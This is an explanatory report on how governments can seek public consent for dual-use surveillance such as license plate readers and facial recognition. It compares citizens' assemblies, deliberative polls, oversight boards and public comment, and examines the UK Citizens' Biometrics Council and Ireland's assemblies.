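# How to Seek Public Consent to Dual-Use AI Surveillance: Citizens' Assemblies, Deliberative Polls, Oversight Boards and Public Comment

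## What public consent to surveillance means and four ways to seek it

An automated license-plate reader is a camera, mounted on a roadside pole or a police car, with software that reads the plate of every passing vehicle. American police forces buy these cameras partly to find stolen cars. Governments acquire a growing number of such AI tools, including face-matching systems and general-purpose language models, for purposes most people accept, and can later use them for purposes the public never discussed. Public consent to surveillance is a community's agreement to the use of such a tool. Governments have four main ways to seek it: citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls, oversight boards for police technology, and the notice-and-comment procedure of US federal agencies.

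License plate readers compare each passing car's plate with a "hot list" of wanted vehicles and alert an officer to any match. They also store the plate, time and place of cars that nobody is looking for, and officers can search that record later to see where a vehicle has been. Most of the controversy concerns the stored record, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. By the end of August 2026, volunteers had mapped more than 137,000 of the cameras across the United States, over 80 percent of them from Flock Safety. No federal law deals specifically with how police use them.

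Fixed plate readers seem to reduce car theft. Criminologists writing in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, compared 216 police agencies that had switched on their first fixed cameras with about 1,800 agencies of similar size. In the following year, motor vehicle theft fell about 11 percent relative to the comparison group, without a matching fall in other property crime. Arrests for vehicle theft also rose, but the rise began months before the cameras went live, so part of it probably reflects a wider push against theft. This is one working paper, which the researchers believe is the first rigorous study of fixed cameras. Still, anyone seeking public consent for plate readers is asking about a tool with a real benefit.

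Police also use records of where cars have been for purposes unrelated to theft. Between January 2025 and March 2026, school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the school district, over half of all their plate searches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found this by analyzing millions of search records. It also found police departments searching plates for job background checks, and 26 agencies doing so over noise complaints. In another set of searches that EFF examined, officers in Texas and Michigan had entered "protest" as the reason.

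The best-known case is from May 2025, when a sheriff's office in Texas searched data from more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who officers believed had ended her own pregnancy. The search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. EFF (2025) reported that the officer logged the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) repeats the sheriff's different account, that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and officers wanted to get her to a hospital. Even on the sheriff's account, nobody had asked residents of the Illinois and Washington towns whether their cameras should be used for this kind of search.

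A *dual-use surveillance capability* is a tool that an agency acquires for an accepted purpose but that can also serve a contested or harmful one. The tool is dual-use from the day it arrives. *Function creep*, which may follow, is the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes other than those first approved. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it more narrowly as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in a system's proper activity, which is therefore open to dispute. Each new use looks like a small extension of the last. An officer can look up a stolen car, then a getaway car, then a parent suspected of lying on a school form without any step feeling like a new policy, even though the system is now used for something different.

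Function creep differs from plain abuse. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) lists more than 100 incidents, including officers who broke the rules by using plate readers to stalk romantic partners. Buford's school officials, by contrast, defended their searches as a proper use of the system, and better discipline does not prevent a use that the people in charge approve of.

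An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that function creep is how surveillance systems normally work, since the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features. Critics usually treat it as a malfunction, but the search logs from plate readers support the essay's view. If so, a town should ask residents whether they accept a searchable record of everybody's movements, under rules that may later change, rather than whether they want cameras that find stolen cars.

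### Why consent has to be collective

The kind of consent a patient gives in a hospital does not work on a public street. European data protection law requires a legal basis for handling personal data, and a person's consent can be one. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepts consent as a basis for video surveillance only in exceptional cases, according to a summary of its draft guidelines on JD Supra, a legal news site. A commentary on Mondaq explains that no operator could collect agreement from everyone in a large area before filming, but that consent could work for monitoring an individual athlete.

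Passers-by get notice instead of a request for consent. The board's own summary, EDPB (2026), calls for a warning sign that names the operator and the purpose, with fuller details at a reception desk or behind a QR code. People who object to the surveillance can refuse it only by taking another road.

Face recognition makes valid consent even harder to obtain. European law sets a higher bar for using biometric data, often requiring explicit consent, and the law-firm alliance Ius Laboris notes that consent to a biometric entry system counts as free only if the operator offers an alternative. An office can offer key cards, but a city can't offer people other streets to use. To exclude people who had refused, police would have to scan every face to find them.

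Drivers do not seem to agree to all this just by choosing to drive. The Congressional Research Service's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2025) explains that in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that people do not voluntarily give up their location records by carrying a phone, partly because modern life is hardly possible without one. Driving seems similarly necessary in most American towns, although lower courts have generally declined to extend the ruling to plate readers.

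A single resident's refusal either stops the cameras for everybody or has no effect, so the decision has to belong to the community. *Public consent* here means agreement that informed people give on a community's behalf, when they could have refused and can still withdraw it.

Each part of that definition excludes real cases. After Ridgeland, Mississippi, installed its cameras, the police chief told the press that they helped with cases from theft to violent crime. EFF later found that the department had also searched plates over employment checks and noise. A resident who approved of the cameras based on the chief's description alone would not have been informed of these uses. Freedom to refuse means that a "no" could have stopped the purchase or changed its terms. Cities can also withdraw, and *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) reports that more than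 80 American cities have canceled plate-reader contracts or let them lapse. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigned against the cameras in California, lists Santa Cruz, where the city council voted in January 2026 to end its contract, and El Cerrito, where the council voted 3–2 in May not to renew. This withdrawal is only partial, since residents of both cities will still drive past cameras in neighboring cities.

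People often mistake acquiescence or favorable survey answers for consent. *Acquiescence* is putting up with a practice without having agreed to it. If a town has had cameras for ten years without protest, that may be because nobody knew what the cameras did. Many of the uses described above became public only because journalists and campaigners obtained the search logs. Favorable survey answers come closer to consent, but respondents usually know little about the tool and have no reason to think that a "no" would stop anything. Their support for using cameras to find stolen cars also doesn't show that they support using them to check school addresses.

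Legal authority is also different from public consent. In October 2026 Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, threw out evidence from a warrantless search that had given a deputy a month of one driver's movements, with more than fifty sightings in several states. The deputy had no apparent reason for the search except the car's California plate. In November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and upheld a similar search, because each camera captures only a snapshot of a car on a public road. Higher courts will have to decide what police may do without a warrant, but their rulings won't settle whether anyone in Oklahoma or Alabama agreed to the cameras. Lewis also held, as Sanders reports, that a court must rule on present facts and may not speculate about what the system will be able to do later, whereas a community deciding whether to accept a dual-use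 tool has to speculate about its future capabilities.

An election is weak evidence that the public agreed to any one surveillance tool. The objection that residents consented when they elected the council that bought the cameras is still a serious one, because elections give officials authority to decide and councils answer to voters. El Cerrito gave up its cameras because a council majority changed course. But an election bundles hundreds of issues together, and a councilor who approves a line in the police budget may know no more about the shared database than the voters do.

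Consent matters mainly because it bears on *legitimacy*. A decision is legitimate if the people it binds have reason to accept it, whether or not they do. Political scientists trace legitimacy to three sources: input (people had a say), throughput (the procedure was fair) and output (the results are good). The 11 percent fall in car theft is evidence about results. A police chief who cites it to a skeptical resident has not shown that the resident had a say or that the procedure was fair. The four methods are meant to provide both.

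### Four methods

#### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a *mini-public*, a group of ordinary people, chosen to mirror the population, who learn about an issue and discuss it. A government, parliament or local authority usually convenes it and sets the question. The organizers invite people at random, then draw a smaller group from those who accept, so that it matches the population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and sometimes region. This selection by lottery is called *sortition*.

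The members then go through learning, deliberation and decision making, the three phases named in *Citizens' assemblies*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank. They first hear from and question experts, interest groups and campaigners. They then talk in small groups, with facilitators who do not work for the convener. Finally, they agree on recommendations. An advisory group with a range of views often checks the materials for balance.

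In this setting, deliberation means weighing evidence and looking for common ground, whereas each side in a debate tries to win and each side in a bargain trades concessions. Moseley and Herman (2026), in *Assessing the potential of citizens' deliberative forums to revitalise political engagement*, take these distinctions from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies that keeps a database of deliberative events. The Institute for Government used that database to calculate that the average citizens' assembly has 85 members, meets for nine days over 17 weeks and costs about £758,000. The average citizens' jury has 46 members, meets for five days over nine weeks and costs about £84,000. The cost figures are rougher than the others because not every organizer reported costs.

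Hintz, Dencik and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society* that ordinary people can handle a subject like machine learning and produce detailed policy proposals. They reviewed British exercises on data and AI, including a 2019 jury in Manchester on AI in criminal justice, hiring and health care. But few of the people invited to such exercises accept, and those who do may care more about the issue than their neighbors, which demographic balancing cannot fully correct. The wider public often doesn't know that an assembly is taking place, which strengthens the objection that a small group cannot consent for everyone.

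The convener usually has no duty to adopt the recommendations. Moseley and Herman describe politicians picking the ones they like and ignoring the rest. In Ireland, however, the recommendations go to a parliamentary committee, and the government must explain why if it rejects any of them.

#### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s to find out what the public would think under good conditions for thinking. A university team usually runs it, with a government, broadcaster or company as sponsor. The researchers survey a random sample, then invite the respondents to an event, typically a weekend with several hundred people, and send them briefing papers that advisers from opposing sides have reviewed. Participants talk in small moderated groups and question panels of competing experts. They then answer the original questionnaire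 again, in private.

Researchers compare participants with a control group, which answers the same questions but does not attend, to see how much of any change is due to the event. Suppose support for police face matching falls by 12 percentage points among participants and by 3 points in the control group over the same weeks. The researchers would attribute the other 9 points to deliberation, since the same news reached both groups. They can also use the first survey to check whether the people who came held different views from those who stayed at home, a check that many assemblies lack.

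A deliberative poll produces a set of percentages. Participants do not negotiate a common text, so nobody has to compromise to reach agreement, but they also do not write conditions of their own. If the questionnaire leaves out how long police may keep the data, the results will not cover it. Nobody has to respond to the results unless the sponsor has promised to. The poll measures what people would accept if they were informed, so a favorable result does not mean they have accepted it.

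#### Oversight boards

An oversight board is a standing body of residents that reviews police technology. The mayor or the city council appoints the members, who are usually unpaid and number a dozen or fewer, so the main cost is staff time. Some places have a surveillance ordinance, a local law that requires disclosure and usually a council vote before police use a new tool. There, the police department sends the board a proposed policy and an assessment of the tool's effects on residents. The board questions officers at public meetings, hears from the public and advises the council, which decides whether to approve, amend or refuse the proposal. In many cities the police must then report every year on how they used the tool.

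An oversight board is the only one of the four methods that continues after the decision, so the same people can notice when police use of the technology changes. But they depend on the records police keep. The criminologists writing in City Journal report that officers in one Missouri city explained 85 percent of their license plate searches with a single word, and that fewer than 3 percent of searches were tied to a criminal case. California's state auditor looked at four agencies in 2020 and found that none had ever audited a user's search.

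The other limit is a lack of power. Hintz and colleagues found the same problem in British bodies that oversee data and AI, though these differ from American police boards. Many could not enforce anything and relied on guidance and ethical frameworks instead. They also gave the public few chances to take part directly.

#### Notice and comment

A US federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must normally follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes the proposed rule and its reasons in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. Anyone may then send written comments, commonly for 30 to 60 days. The agency reads them and publishes a final rule that answers the significant points. If it ignores a serious objection, a court can strike the rule down.

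Nobody selects the participants in public comment. Companies, campaign groups and people with strong feelings write in, and an agency may receive anywhere from a handful of comments to millions. The agency does not count comments as votes, so one letter that exposes a legal flaw can matter more than ten thousand copies of a form letter. Commenters read the agency's case for the rule and whatever else they find, and no facilitator makes sure they hear the other side.

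Of the four methods, public comment carries the firmest duty to reply, and courts enforce it, but it makes no attempt to hear from a cross-section of the public. It also doesn't cover many surveillance decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to contracts, so a federal agency can often buy a tool without asking for comments, and the Act does not apply to local police departments.

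### Five tests

Whether such an exercise produced consent depends on who was asked and when, what they knew, what force their answer had, and whether it lasted when circumstances changed.

Deciding whom to ask is difficult because some people are watched more than others. Keener, Finn and Baird (2026), in *Surveillance Inequality*, mapped plate readers in Hampton Roads, a metropolitan area in Virginia, and found them concentrated in mostly Black and high-poverty neighborhoods. Suppose the most heavily watched neighborhoods hold a tenth of a region's people. An assembly of 85 that mirrors the region will have eight or nine members from those neighborhoods, and the other 76 or so could approve surveillance that falls mainly on this minority without any of its votes. Organizers can give the most-watched residents extra seats or publish their answers separately, and Hintz and colleagues record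 calls to put affected communities first. With extra seats, however, the group no longer mirrors the whole population. None of the four methods resolves this problem by design, so it helps to check in each case what the most-watched people said as well as what the majority said.

People asked to consent to a dual-use tool need to know about the uses its buyer does not advertise, including who else can search the data, how long it is kept and what a software update could add. Whoever commissions the exercise has a good deal of control over what participants learn. Hintz and colleagues found that participatory exercises affected policy most directly when their focus was narrow, but that a narrow focus also lets the commissioning body steer what participants see as the issue. They warn of "participation-washing", where the exercise is used to legitimize a decision already made.

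How easily the public can refuse a surveillance tool depends partly on timing. Before a police department buys the tool, people can still say they do not want it. Once the department has signed a contract and detectives have built cases on the data, discussion tends to move to safeguards, and refusal starts to look like taking something away from the police.

The public's answer may place no obligation on officials, require them to reply in public, or bind them through a vote. Consent probably does not require letting a randomly chosen group make the final decision, since elected officials have a fair claim to make it. But if officials would have done the same thing whatever people said, people had no way to refuse.

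Function creep puts the most strain on the requirement that consent last. Illinois lawmakers authorized plate readers in 2020 to help investigate expressway shootings, carjackings and other crimes. In 2023 they barred sharing plate data with police who were investigating out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants. Two years later a state audit found that US Customs and Border Protection had gained access to Illinois camera data, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). The official behind the audit did not say that the agency was looking for immigration information, according to another news report, *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies*. Still, even with legal limits in place, the data went to an agency that few people in Illinois would have had in mind in 2020.

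The change can also come through the hot list. Police departments commonly let their cameras check plates against FBI lists with headings such as "Stolen Vehicle" and "Missing Person". EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (June 2026) disclosed that one hot list in use across the country targets immigrants on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement. A town that agreed to alerts for stolen cars could have ended up helping with immigration arrests without changing its cameras.

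## The Citizens' Biometrics Council in the United Kingdom

Fifty members of the British public met over nine months in 2020 to work out what is acceptable in the use of biometric technologies. These technologies measure a feature of the body, such as a face, fingerprint or voice, to identify people or confirm who they are. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization that the charitable Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018 to study the social effects of data and AI, convened the group, called the Citizens' Biometrics Council. The council's members learned a lot and gave detailed advice, but nobody with the power to act on it had promised to respond.

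### Why the Institute convened it

South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police began trials of live facial recognition in 2016. Cameras scanned the faces of people walking past, and software compared each one with a watchlist of people the police wanted to find. No act of Parliament dealt specifically with the practice. In July 2019 the Institute called for a moratorium on facial recognition until the country had settled the conditions for using it responsibly.

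That month the polling company YouGov surveyed 4,109 British adults for the Ada Lovelace Institute. *Countermeasures* (2022) reports that 70 percent thought police should be able to use facial recognition in crowds and public spaces if it helped reduce crime, but 55 percent wanted the government to restrict police to specific uses, such as checking footage from crime scenes. At least a quarter of respondents must have held both views. A survey can't show how they reconciled the two, or what they would think after learning how the systems work, so the Institute set up the Council to find out.

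Acceptance in the survey also differed by ethnicity, which a single national figure would not show. Half of white respondents accepted day-to-day police use with safeguards, compared with 34 percent of Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents.

### Recruitment, sessions and witnesses

A market research agency recruited the Council's members to fill quotas rather than drawing them by lottery. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021) lists age, gender, ethnicity, disability and social background among the criteria, along with attitudes to the use of data, so that the group would not consist only of people worried about data use. The agency recruited two groups of 30, one around Bristol and one around Manchester, partly to avoid over-representing London. Some members dropped out when the pandemic began, and the organizers replaced some of them. The final figure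 of 50 counts those who attended most of the workshops.

Recruiting by quota let the Institute give extra places to people whom biometric systems may harm more. The Council's views therefore can't be treated as an estimate of what an informed British public would think, as a deliberative poll's results might be, and the Institute did not intend them to be. It paid members for each workshop, which makes it easier for people who can't afford to give up a weekend to take part.

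Each group was due to meet for three weekends in early 2020. In the first, members learned how the technologies work and settled on their central question, what is or isn't OK in the use of biometrics. The second covered privacy, consent, bias and public safety. In the third, they looked at the law and wrote recommendations.

The lockdown of March 2020 stopped the program when Bristol had finished two weekends and Manchester one. The organizers waited until September, then moved the rest onto Zoom in sessions of up to two hours, with an online forum for materials and homework. Some members found it easier to speak up from home, and experts could join briefly without traveling, but members could no longer sketch ideas together on paper. The Institute reports a total of 60 hours. Three full weekends would have taken only 36 hours per group, so that total almost certainly combines both groups,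 and each member probably put in about 30 hours. In size and length, the Council was closer to an average citizens' jury than to an average citizens' assembly.

During the break, the Black Lives Matter protests put police treatment of Black people in the news, and people got used to checking in at restaurants with their phones. In August the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, overturning a 2019 High Court judgment and citing "fundamental deficiencies" in the legal framework. The legal position had therefore changed by the time members wrote their recommendations in October.

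The fourteen expert speakers included two staff members of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, and the former holders of two posts that oversaw police biometrics and public cameras. Others came from the Metropolitan Police, technology companies, the campaign group Big Brother Watch and universities. An oversight group advised on the topics and on balance. Three of its members, from the ICO, the Metropolitan Police and the identity-checking company Yoti, also spoke as experts, so they helped to judge the balance of evidence they partly supplied. Hopkins Van Mil, a company that specializes in public dialogue, facilitated the discussions. A separate firm, Ursus Consulting, observed the workshops to evaluate them.

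The Institute also set up three "Community Voices" groups for people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people. Each had between seven and twelve members, whom the organizers found through charities and community groups. They met for about two hours before the main workshops to say what the Council should look at, and for another two hours afterward to comment on the findings. At least one person from each group also sat on the Council.

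This helped, but not equally for everyone, since giving people seats does not ensure that other members take up their concerns. Bias and discrimination became central themes, and members talked about being stopped by police and about voice recognition that might guess a man's sexuality from a lisp. But members of the LGBTQI+ group pointed out that the Council had spent far more time on race than on prejudice against gay and transgender people. One participant said that when people raise such issues, others sometimes respond with silence.

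### What members recommended and where they differed

The Council produced 31 recommendations but did not vote on them. Small groups wrote their own statements, and the Institute published them all with minor edits, describing them as a range of conclusions and not a consensus. This preserved minority views that a compromise text might have left out, but readers can't tell how many members supported each statement.

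In the largest group of statements, nine of the 31, members asked for new law and an independent regulator. They proposed a Biometrics Act, reviewed every year, with penalties that could include prison. They wanted one body to replace several overlapping ones, and some wanted it to license each use in advance. Members also wanted fines larger than the profit from breaking the rules. In one statement, they asked that nobody roll out biometric technologies on a large scale until the laws exist.

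Their reasoning was based partly on the watchlists. After a speaker explained that police use the cameras to look only for people on a list, one member replied that anything could put a person on it, including having attended an Extinction Rebellion climate protest. Members were interested in safeguards such as immediate deletion of data, but noticed that police often applied them at their own discretion. They also worried that harmless uses would make people accept more controversial ones. People used to unlocking phones and entering gyms with their faces might put up less resistance when the police adopted the same technology. This resembles function creep, except that people's tolerance of the technology spreads and no single system has to change its purpose.

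Consent gave members the most trouble. In two statements, members required it almost without exception. In one they rejected any biometric technology that does not have informed consent at the heart of its design, and in the other they ruled out assumed consent. Taken literally, either statement would end live facial recognition on the street, because the camera scans everyone. Other members saw that people planning crimes would opt out, and that a shop gives people no choice if its sign treats entering as agreement. Several therefore thought that a shop or gym should ask each person and offer an equally good alternative. For public safety or public health, they thought the public as a whole could agree after open debate and with strict oversight, which is close to public consent, though they did not use the term.

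In one statement, members asked for 99 percent accuracy in police systems and at least 95 percent elsewhere, while in another they insisted on 100 percent. If 99 percent accuracy means that one innocent passer-by in a hundred sets off a false alert, a camera that scans 20,000 innocent people in a day would flag 200 of them. When speakers asked members to imagine a system that never made an error, most thought it would need the same safeguards, because a perfect system would also be more powerful for watching people.

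The Council's members disagreed about police use. In one statement they recorded "mixed views": cameras outside a railway station seem acceptable, but body-worn cameras do not, because they affect Black people and other minorities more. Some members hoped software might be less prejudiced than officers who stop and search people. Others expected it to reproduce the prejudice, and one said that adding technology to stop and search would not increase young Black men's trust in the police. Some put the safety of the group above individual rights, while others held that certain rights must never give way. The Council did not call for a general ban on police facial recognition, and 65 percent of respondents to the 2019 survey opposed one.

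### What happened to the advice

While the Council was meeting, Matthew Ryder, a senior barrister, was reviewing how the law of England and Wales governs biometric data. The Ada Lovelace Institute had commissioned the review and promised on its project web page to carry the Council's recommendations into it. But the two exercises ran mostly in parallel. Ryder's team interviewed 24 people, including police, ministers, regulators and campaigners, and finished in February 2021, a month before the Institute published the recommendations.

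The Ryder Review concluded in June 2022 that the law was not fit for purpose. Data protection law reserves its strictest protections for biometric data that identifies a particular person, so those protections may not cover a system that guesses someone's mood or ethnicity. Human rights law binds public authorities but generally not companies. The former Biometrics Commissioner told the team that officials could easily sideline the post, since they had no duty to consider its recommendations. Ryder called for a new statute and a national ethics board. The board would publish its advice, and a public body that went against it would have 14 days to publish its reasons, according to ITPro's *Review calls for urgent new laws over use of biometric technology*.

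The Institute combined both exercises in *Countermeasures*, published the same month. It asked for an act of Parliament covering public bodies and companies, and for a regulator that would check risky uses before they began. Until Parliament passed the law, it wanted a moratorium on identifying people in public places by comparing them with a list. A group of Council members had commented on a draft in January 2022. The moratorium probably went further than the Council, whose members had objected to large-scale use before legislation but disagreed about policing. The Institute had favored a moratorium before it recruited any Council members, so that position can't have come from the Council's advice.

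The government did not take up the proposal. Members had asked for stronger oversight in one place, but in 2022 the government planned to abolish the office of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and share out its work. Guidance from the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, did not bind police forces. In May 2025 the Institute tried again, calling for risk-based legislation and a single regulator. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK* describes how the Institute compared police guidance with the standards the Court of Appeal had set in 2020 and found that the guidance met only some of them.

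The ICO was more responsive. In November 2022, while drafting guidance for organizations that use biometric data, it worked with the Institute to bring members back to comment on its plans. Hopkins Van Mil wrote to all the original members, and 32 volunteered within 48 hours. Thirty took part in three online workshops lasting just over five hours in total, where ICO staff presented their proposals and answered questions.

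Members were pleased that the ICO had used their earlier advice. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) quotes one who felt more confident because the plans dealt with fairness, consent and transparency. But members doubted that the ICO could enforce much. Some thought a very large company would treat a fine of several million pounds as a cost of doing business. Others asked how the ICO would even find out who was using biometrics, and suggested a public register. When given the choice, 25 of 29 preferred binding rules to general guidance. Many still wanted legislation, which they knew the ICO could not pass.

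The ICO publicly acknowledged that the discussions had helped it frame what the law requires of organizations. The Ada Lovelace Institute published the members' views on 18 August 2023. The ICO released the draft guidance the same day, and anyone could comment on it until 20 October. This is the clearest example of the Council's influence, and it concerned how to apply existing law.

Parliament has passed none of the legislation that members wanted, but ministers promised some of it in November 2026, after their own consultation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out plans for a specific law on police use, an independent watchdog, independent testing for bias and a legal code for businesses. Each resembles something the Council had asked for six years earlier. The announcement did not include advance licensing, a public register or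 a way to opt out. One of the Council's statements had asked the government to wait for the law before expanding use of the technology, but the government had already paid to triple the number of police vans with live facial recognition.

The Council's share of the credit is hard to establish. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) lists a survey of 3,920 adults and discussions with under-represented groups among its evidence, but not the Council. Judges, commissioners and parliamentary committees had also criticized the existing law for years.

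### Did the experts decide the outcome?

Members of a panel start out knowing little about the subject, so whoever chooses the experts may also determine the conclusions. For example, in a much smaller exercise in the summer of 2019, three researchers held a one-day citizens' jury on what would make data-driven systems trustworthy. Two of the researchers gave the expert talks to the twelve jurors, and the third facilitated.

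The jurors drew up a list of criteria before the first talk and revised it afterward. The speaker had described five benefits and five risks, ending with the risk that people defer to a computer because it seems objective. Most of the questions that followed were about this last risk. The jurors then added six criteria, four of which came directly from that risk, including a demand for human oversight. None of the new criteria reached the top five when the jurors ranked the whole list that morning, but the five they agreed on at the end of the day included a human fail-safe. The researchers concluded that their choice of topic had shaped the result, and that any other expert would have shaped it too.

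The Council heard from fourteen speakers with conflicting interests, so no single talk could steer it. A view that all the speakers shared could influence it more. One member found it remarkable that "everyone, without fail" had told them the matter needed sorting out. The ICO and both former commissioners had already argued publicly that the law was out of date, and speakers from all three offices addressed the Council. Its main demand, new legislation, partly repeated what the speakers had told it.

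Still, the witnesses seem to have agreed because the law really was unclear. The Court of Appeal reached a similar view on police facial recognition without any involvement from the Institute, and so did a House of Lords committee in 2022. Members could also disagree with a speaker without hearing from a rival expert. When the ICO presented its plans in November 2022, with no such expert on the program, members told it that guidance was not enough and that its powers looked weak. Removing expert influence altogether would leave an organizer with a group that had learned nothing, which a survey can provide more cheaply.

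The order of the program may have had a subtler effect. Developers, police and regulators spoke in the first weekend, when members were deciding on their question, and civil rights advocates spoke in the second. That could have led members to ask how to use biometrics safely rather than whether to use them at all. The Institute's preference for a moratorium might have influenced them in the opposite direction. The Institute reports no notable differences between Bristol and Manchester, but both groups followed the same program, so their agreement doesn't rule out either effect. A better check would give two groups different speakers, or the same speakers in a different order, and compare their recommendations.

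### The Council and the five tests

The Council did well at including people with a particular stake in the issue. However, the Institute reported the Community Voices discussions only as part of its general account, so readers cannot compare the conclusions of, say, the ethnic minority group with those of the whole Council. The members also came from around Bristol and Manchester, whereas the best-known police trials had taken place in Cardiff and London.

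The Council's strongest point is its members' knowledge. Over about 30 hours, they heard from a police force and one of its fiercest critics, and they raised on their own the question of who goes on a watchlist. Two years later, the facilitators planned time for a refresher on the subject but found that the members didn't need it.

The Council met in 2020, when no specific law existed and members could still influence the shape of one. But police had already been using live facial recognition for about four years, so it was too late for the panel to say whether the trials should begin.

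The members who returned in 2022 still wanted binding law, though they were volunteers and may have cared more than the rest. Wider public opinion did not turn against the police. In a later survey by the ICO, 63 percent of respondents were comfortable with police facial recognition, although differences in method make it risky to compare this with the 2019 figures. Meanwhile, police have begun to install permanent cameras as well as sending out vans. The Council has no standing role, so nobody is required to ask its members whether they would accept the permanent cameras.

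The Council's process fell short of consent because its members' answer was not binding. They were free to say no, but the government could reject their advice without giving a reason, and the police could go on using the cameras. Even a promise to reply would have helped somewhat, because officials who must explain a refusal in public have to at least find an argument for it. Ryder's 14-day rule would have created such a duty, but only toward his proposed ethics board.

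The Institute's independence had some advantages. The Council could discuss gyms, schools and supermarkets as well as the police, and could ask whether a use was needed at all, whereas a police force that commissioned a panel would probably have asked which safeguards live facial recognition needs. Nobody could fairly accuse the government of using the Council to approve a decision already made, since the government had not set it up. The Council's broad remit probably reduced its influence on policy, as one would expect from the findings of Hintz and colleagues.

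An independent convener could keep that breadth and still ask for a commitment in advance. Before the first workshop, the Institute could have asked the Home Office to promise in writing to answer each recommendation by a fixed date. If the Home Office had refused, members would have known how much their recommendations were likely to count before they gave up their weekends.

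## Citizens' assemblies in Ireland and France and what followed their advice

Ireland's best-known citizens' assemblies considered abortion and later gender equality, and France's considered climate change. None concerned surveillance, but their advice got further than that of the Citizens' Biometrics Council, which nobody in power had promised to answer. In both countries the state set up the assembly, and its proposals then reached a parliament or a national vote, so what members recommended can be compared with what became law.

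### Ireland's assembly on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution. It gave a fetus a right to life equal to that of the pregnant woman, which ruled out abortion in almost all circumstances. Only another referendum could remove the amendment. In 2016 the Irish parliament set up a citizens' assembly of 99 people chosen by lottery and chaired by a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy. Members spent five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 on their first topic, abortion, and heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women with personal experience.

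Members voted by secret ballot on the last weekend. The 91 present on the first day rejected the existing restrictions by almost seven to one, according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time*. They then chose to replace or amend the constitutional article rather than repeal it, by a margin of 12 percentage points. They also decided, by 14 points, that the new text should expressly authorize parliament to legislate on abortion.

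The next day members approved 13 grounds for legal abortion, according to Irish Legal News' *Citizens' Assembly backs liberalisation of abortion law*. The broadest, access with no restriction as to reasons, passed by 52 votes to 29, with six members giving no opinion. Her.ie reported that 25 of the 52 wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 23 wanted 22 weeks and four wanted no limit. Twelve weeks became the headline figure because all 52 could accept access up to at least that point, although fewer than half wanted the limit set there.

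The vote to replace the amendment confused people because campaigners had spent years demanding "repeal". I-CONnect's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly* attributes the confusion partly to the order of the ballots. Members had to choose between repealing and replacing on Saturday, before they had voted on what a replacement would contain, so their choice looked cautious until Sunday's voting produced a liberal result.

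A parliamentary committee then held its own hearings and reported in December 2017. It agreed with the assembly that abortion should be allowed up to 12 weeks without restriction as to reasons. But it preferred repeal without a replacement clause, and it rejected later abortions for non-fatal fetal abnormalities, which the assembly had accepted. The government followed the committee on the content of the law but, on its lawyers' advice, asked voters to approve a clause allowing parliament to regulate abortion, which was close to the assembly's proposal. On 25 May 2018, 66.4 percent voted yes on a turnout of 64 percent.

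It is hard to say how much of this result the assembly caused. Newstalk noted in 2017 that the first day's vote was broadly in line with recent public opinion, so members had probably not moved far ahead of the country. The assembly may have mattered more to politicians, who had avoided the subject and could now see ordinary people discuss it and reach a clear majority. The public also knew about it, which is unusual. About two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly, and around half could identify core features such as random selection, according to a survey cited by Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*

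The assembly over-represented the middle and upper classes and people with more education. But Irish voters as a whole, including those the assembly under-represented, made the decision in a referendum.

The referendum also resembles a vote on a dual-use tool in that voters approved a power whose first use they knew but whose later uses they could not foresee. The new clause gives parliament an open power to regulate abortion, and before the vote the government published an outline of the law it meant to pass, including the 12-week limit. Residents who approve license plate readers to find stolen cars are in much the same position.

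### The failed referendums of March 2024

A second Irish assembly, on gender equality, met in 2020 and 2021. It recommended replacing a passage in the 1937 constitution that praises a woman's "life within the home" and says the state should try to spare mothers from having to take a job. The new wording would apply to both sexes and oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. Members also wanted the constitution to protect families not based on marriage and to mention gender equality explicitly.

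A parliamentary committee drafted wording that kept the duty to take "reasonable measures", but the government replaced this with a commitment that the state would "strive to support" care. The government also limited the provision to care that family members give one another, dropping care in the wider community. It proposed to protect families founded on marriage or "other durable relationships", a term it left the courts to interpret. It did not put the gender equality clause to a vote.

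On 8 March 2024 voters rejected the family amendment by 67.7 percent and the care amendment by 73.9 percent, although the main parties supported both. Some opponents thought "strive" would give carers nothing they could enforce. Disability campaigners objected that the text treated care as a job for relatives. Others voted no because they wanted to keep the constitution's reference to mothers, so the assembly's own wording might also have failed.

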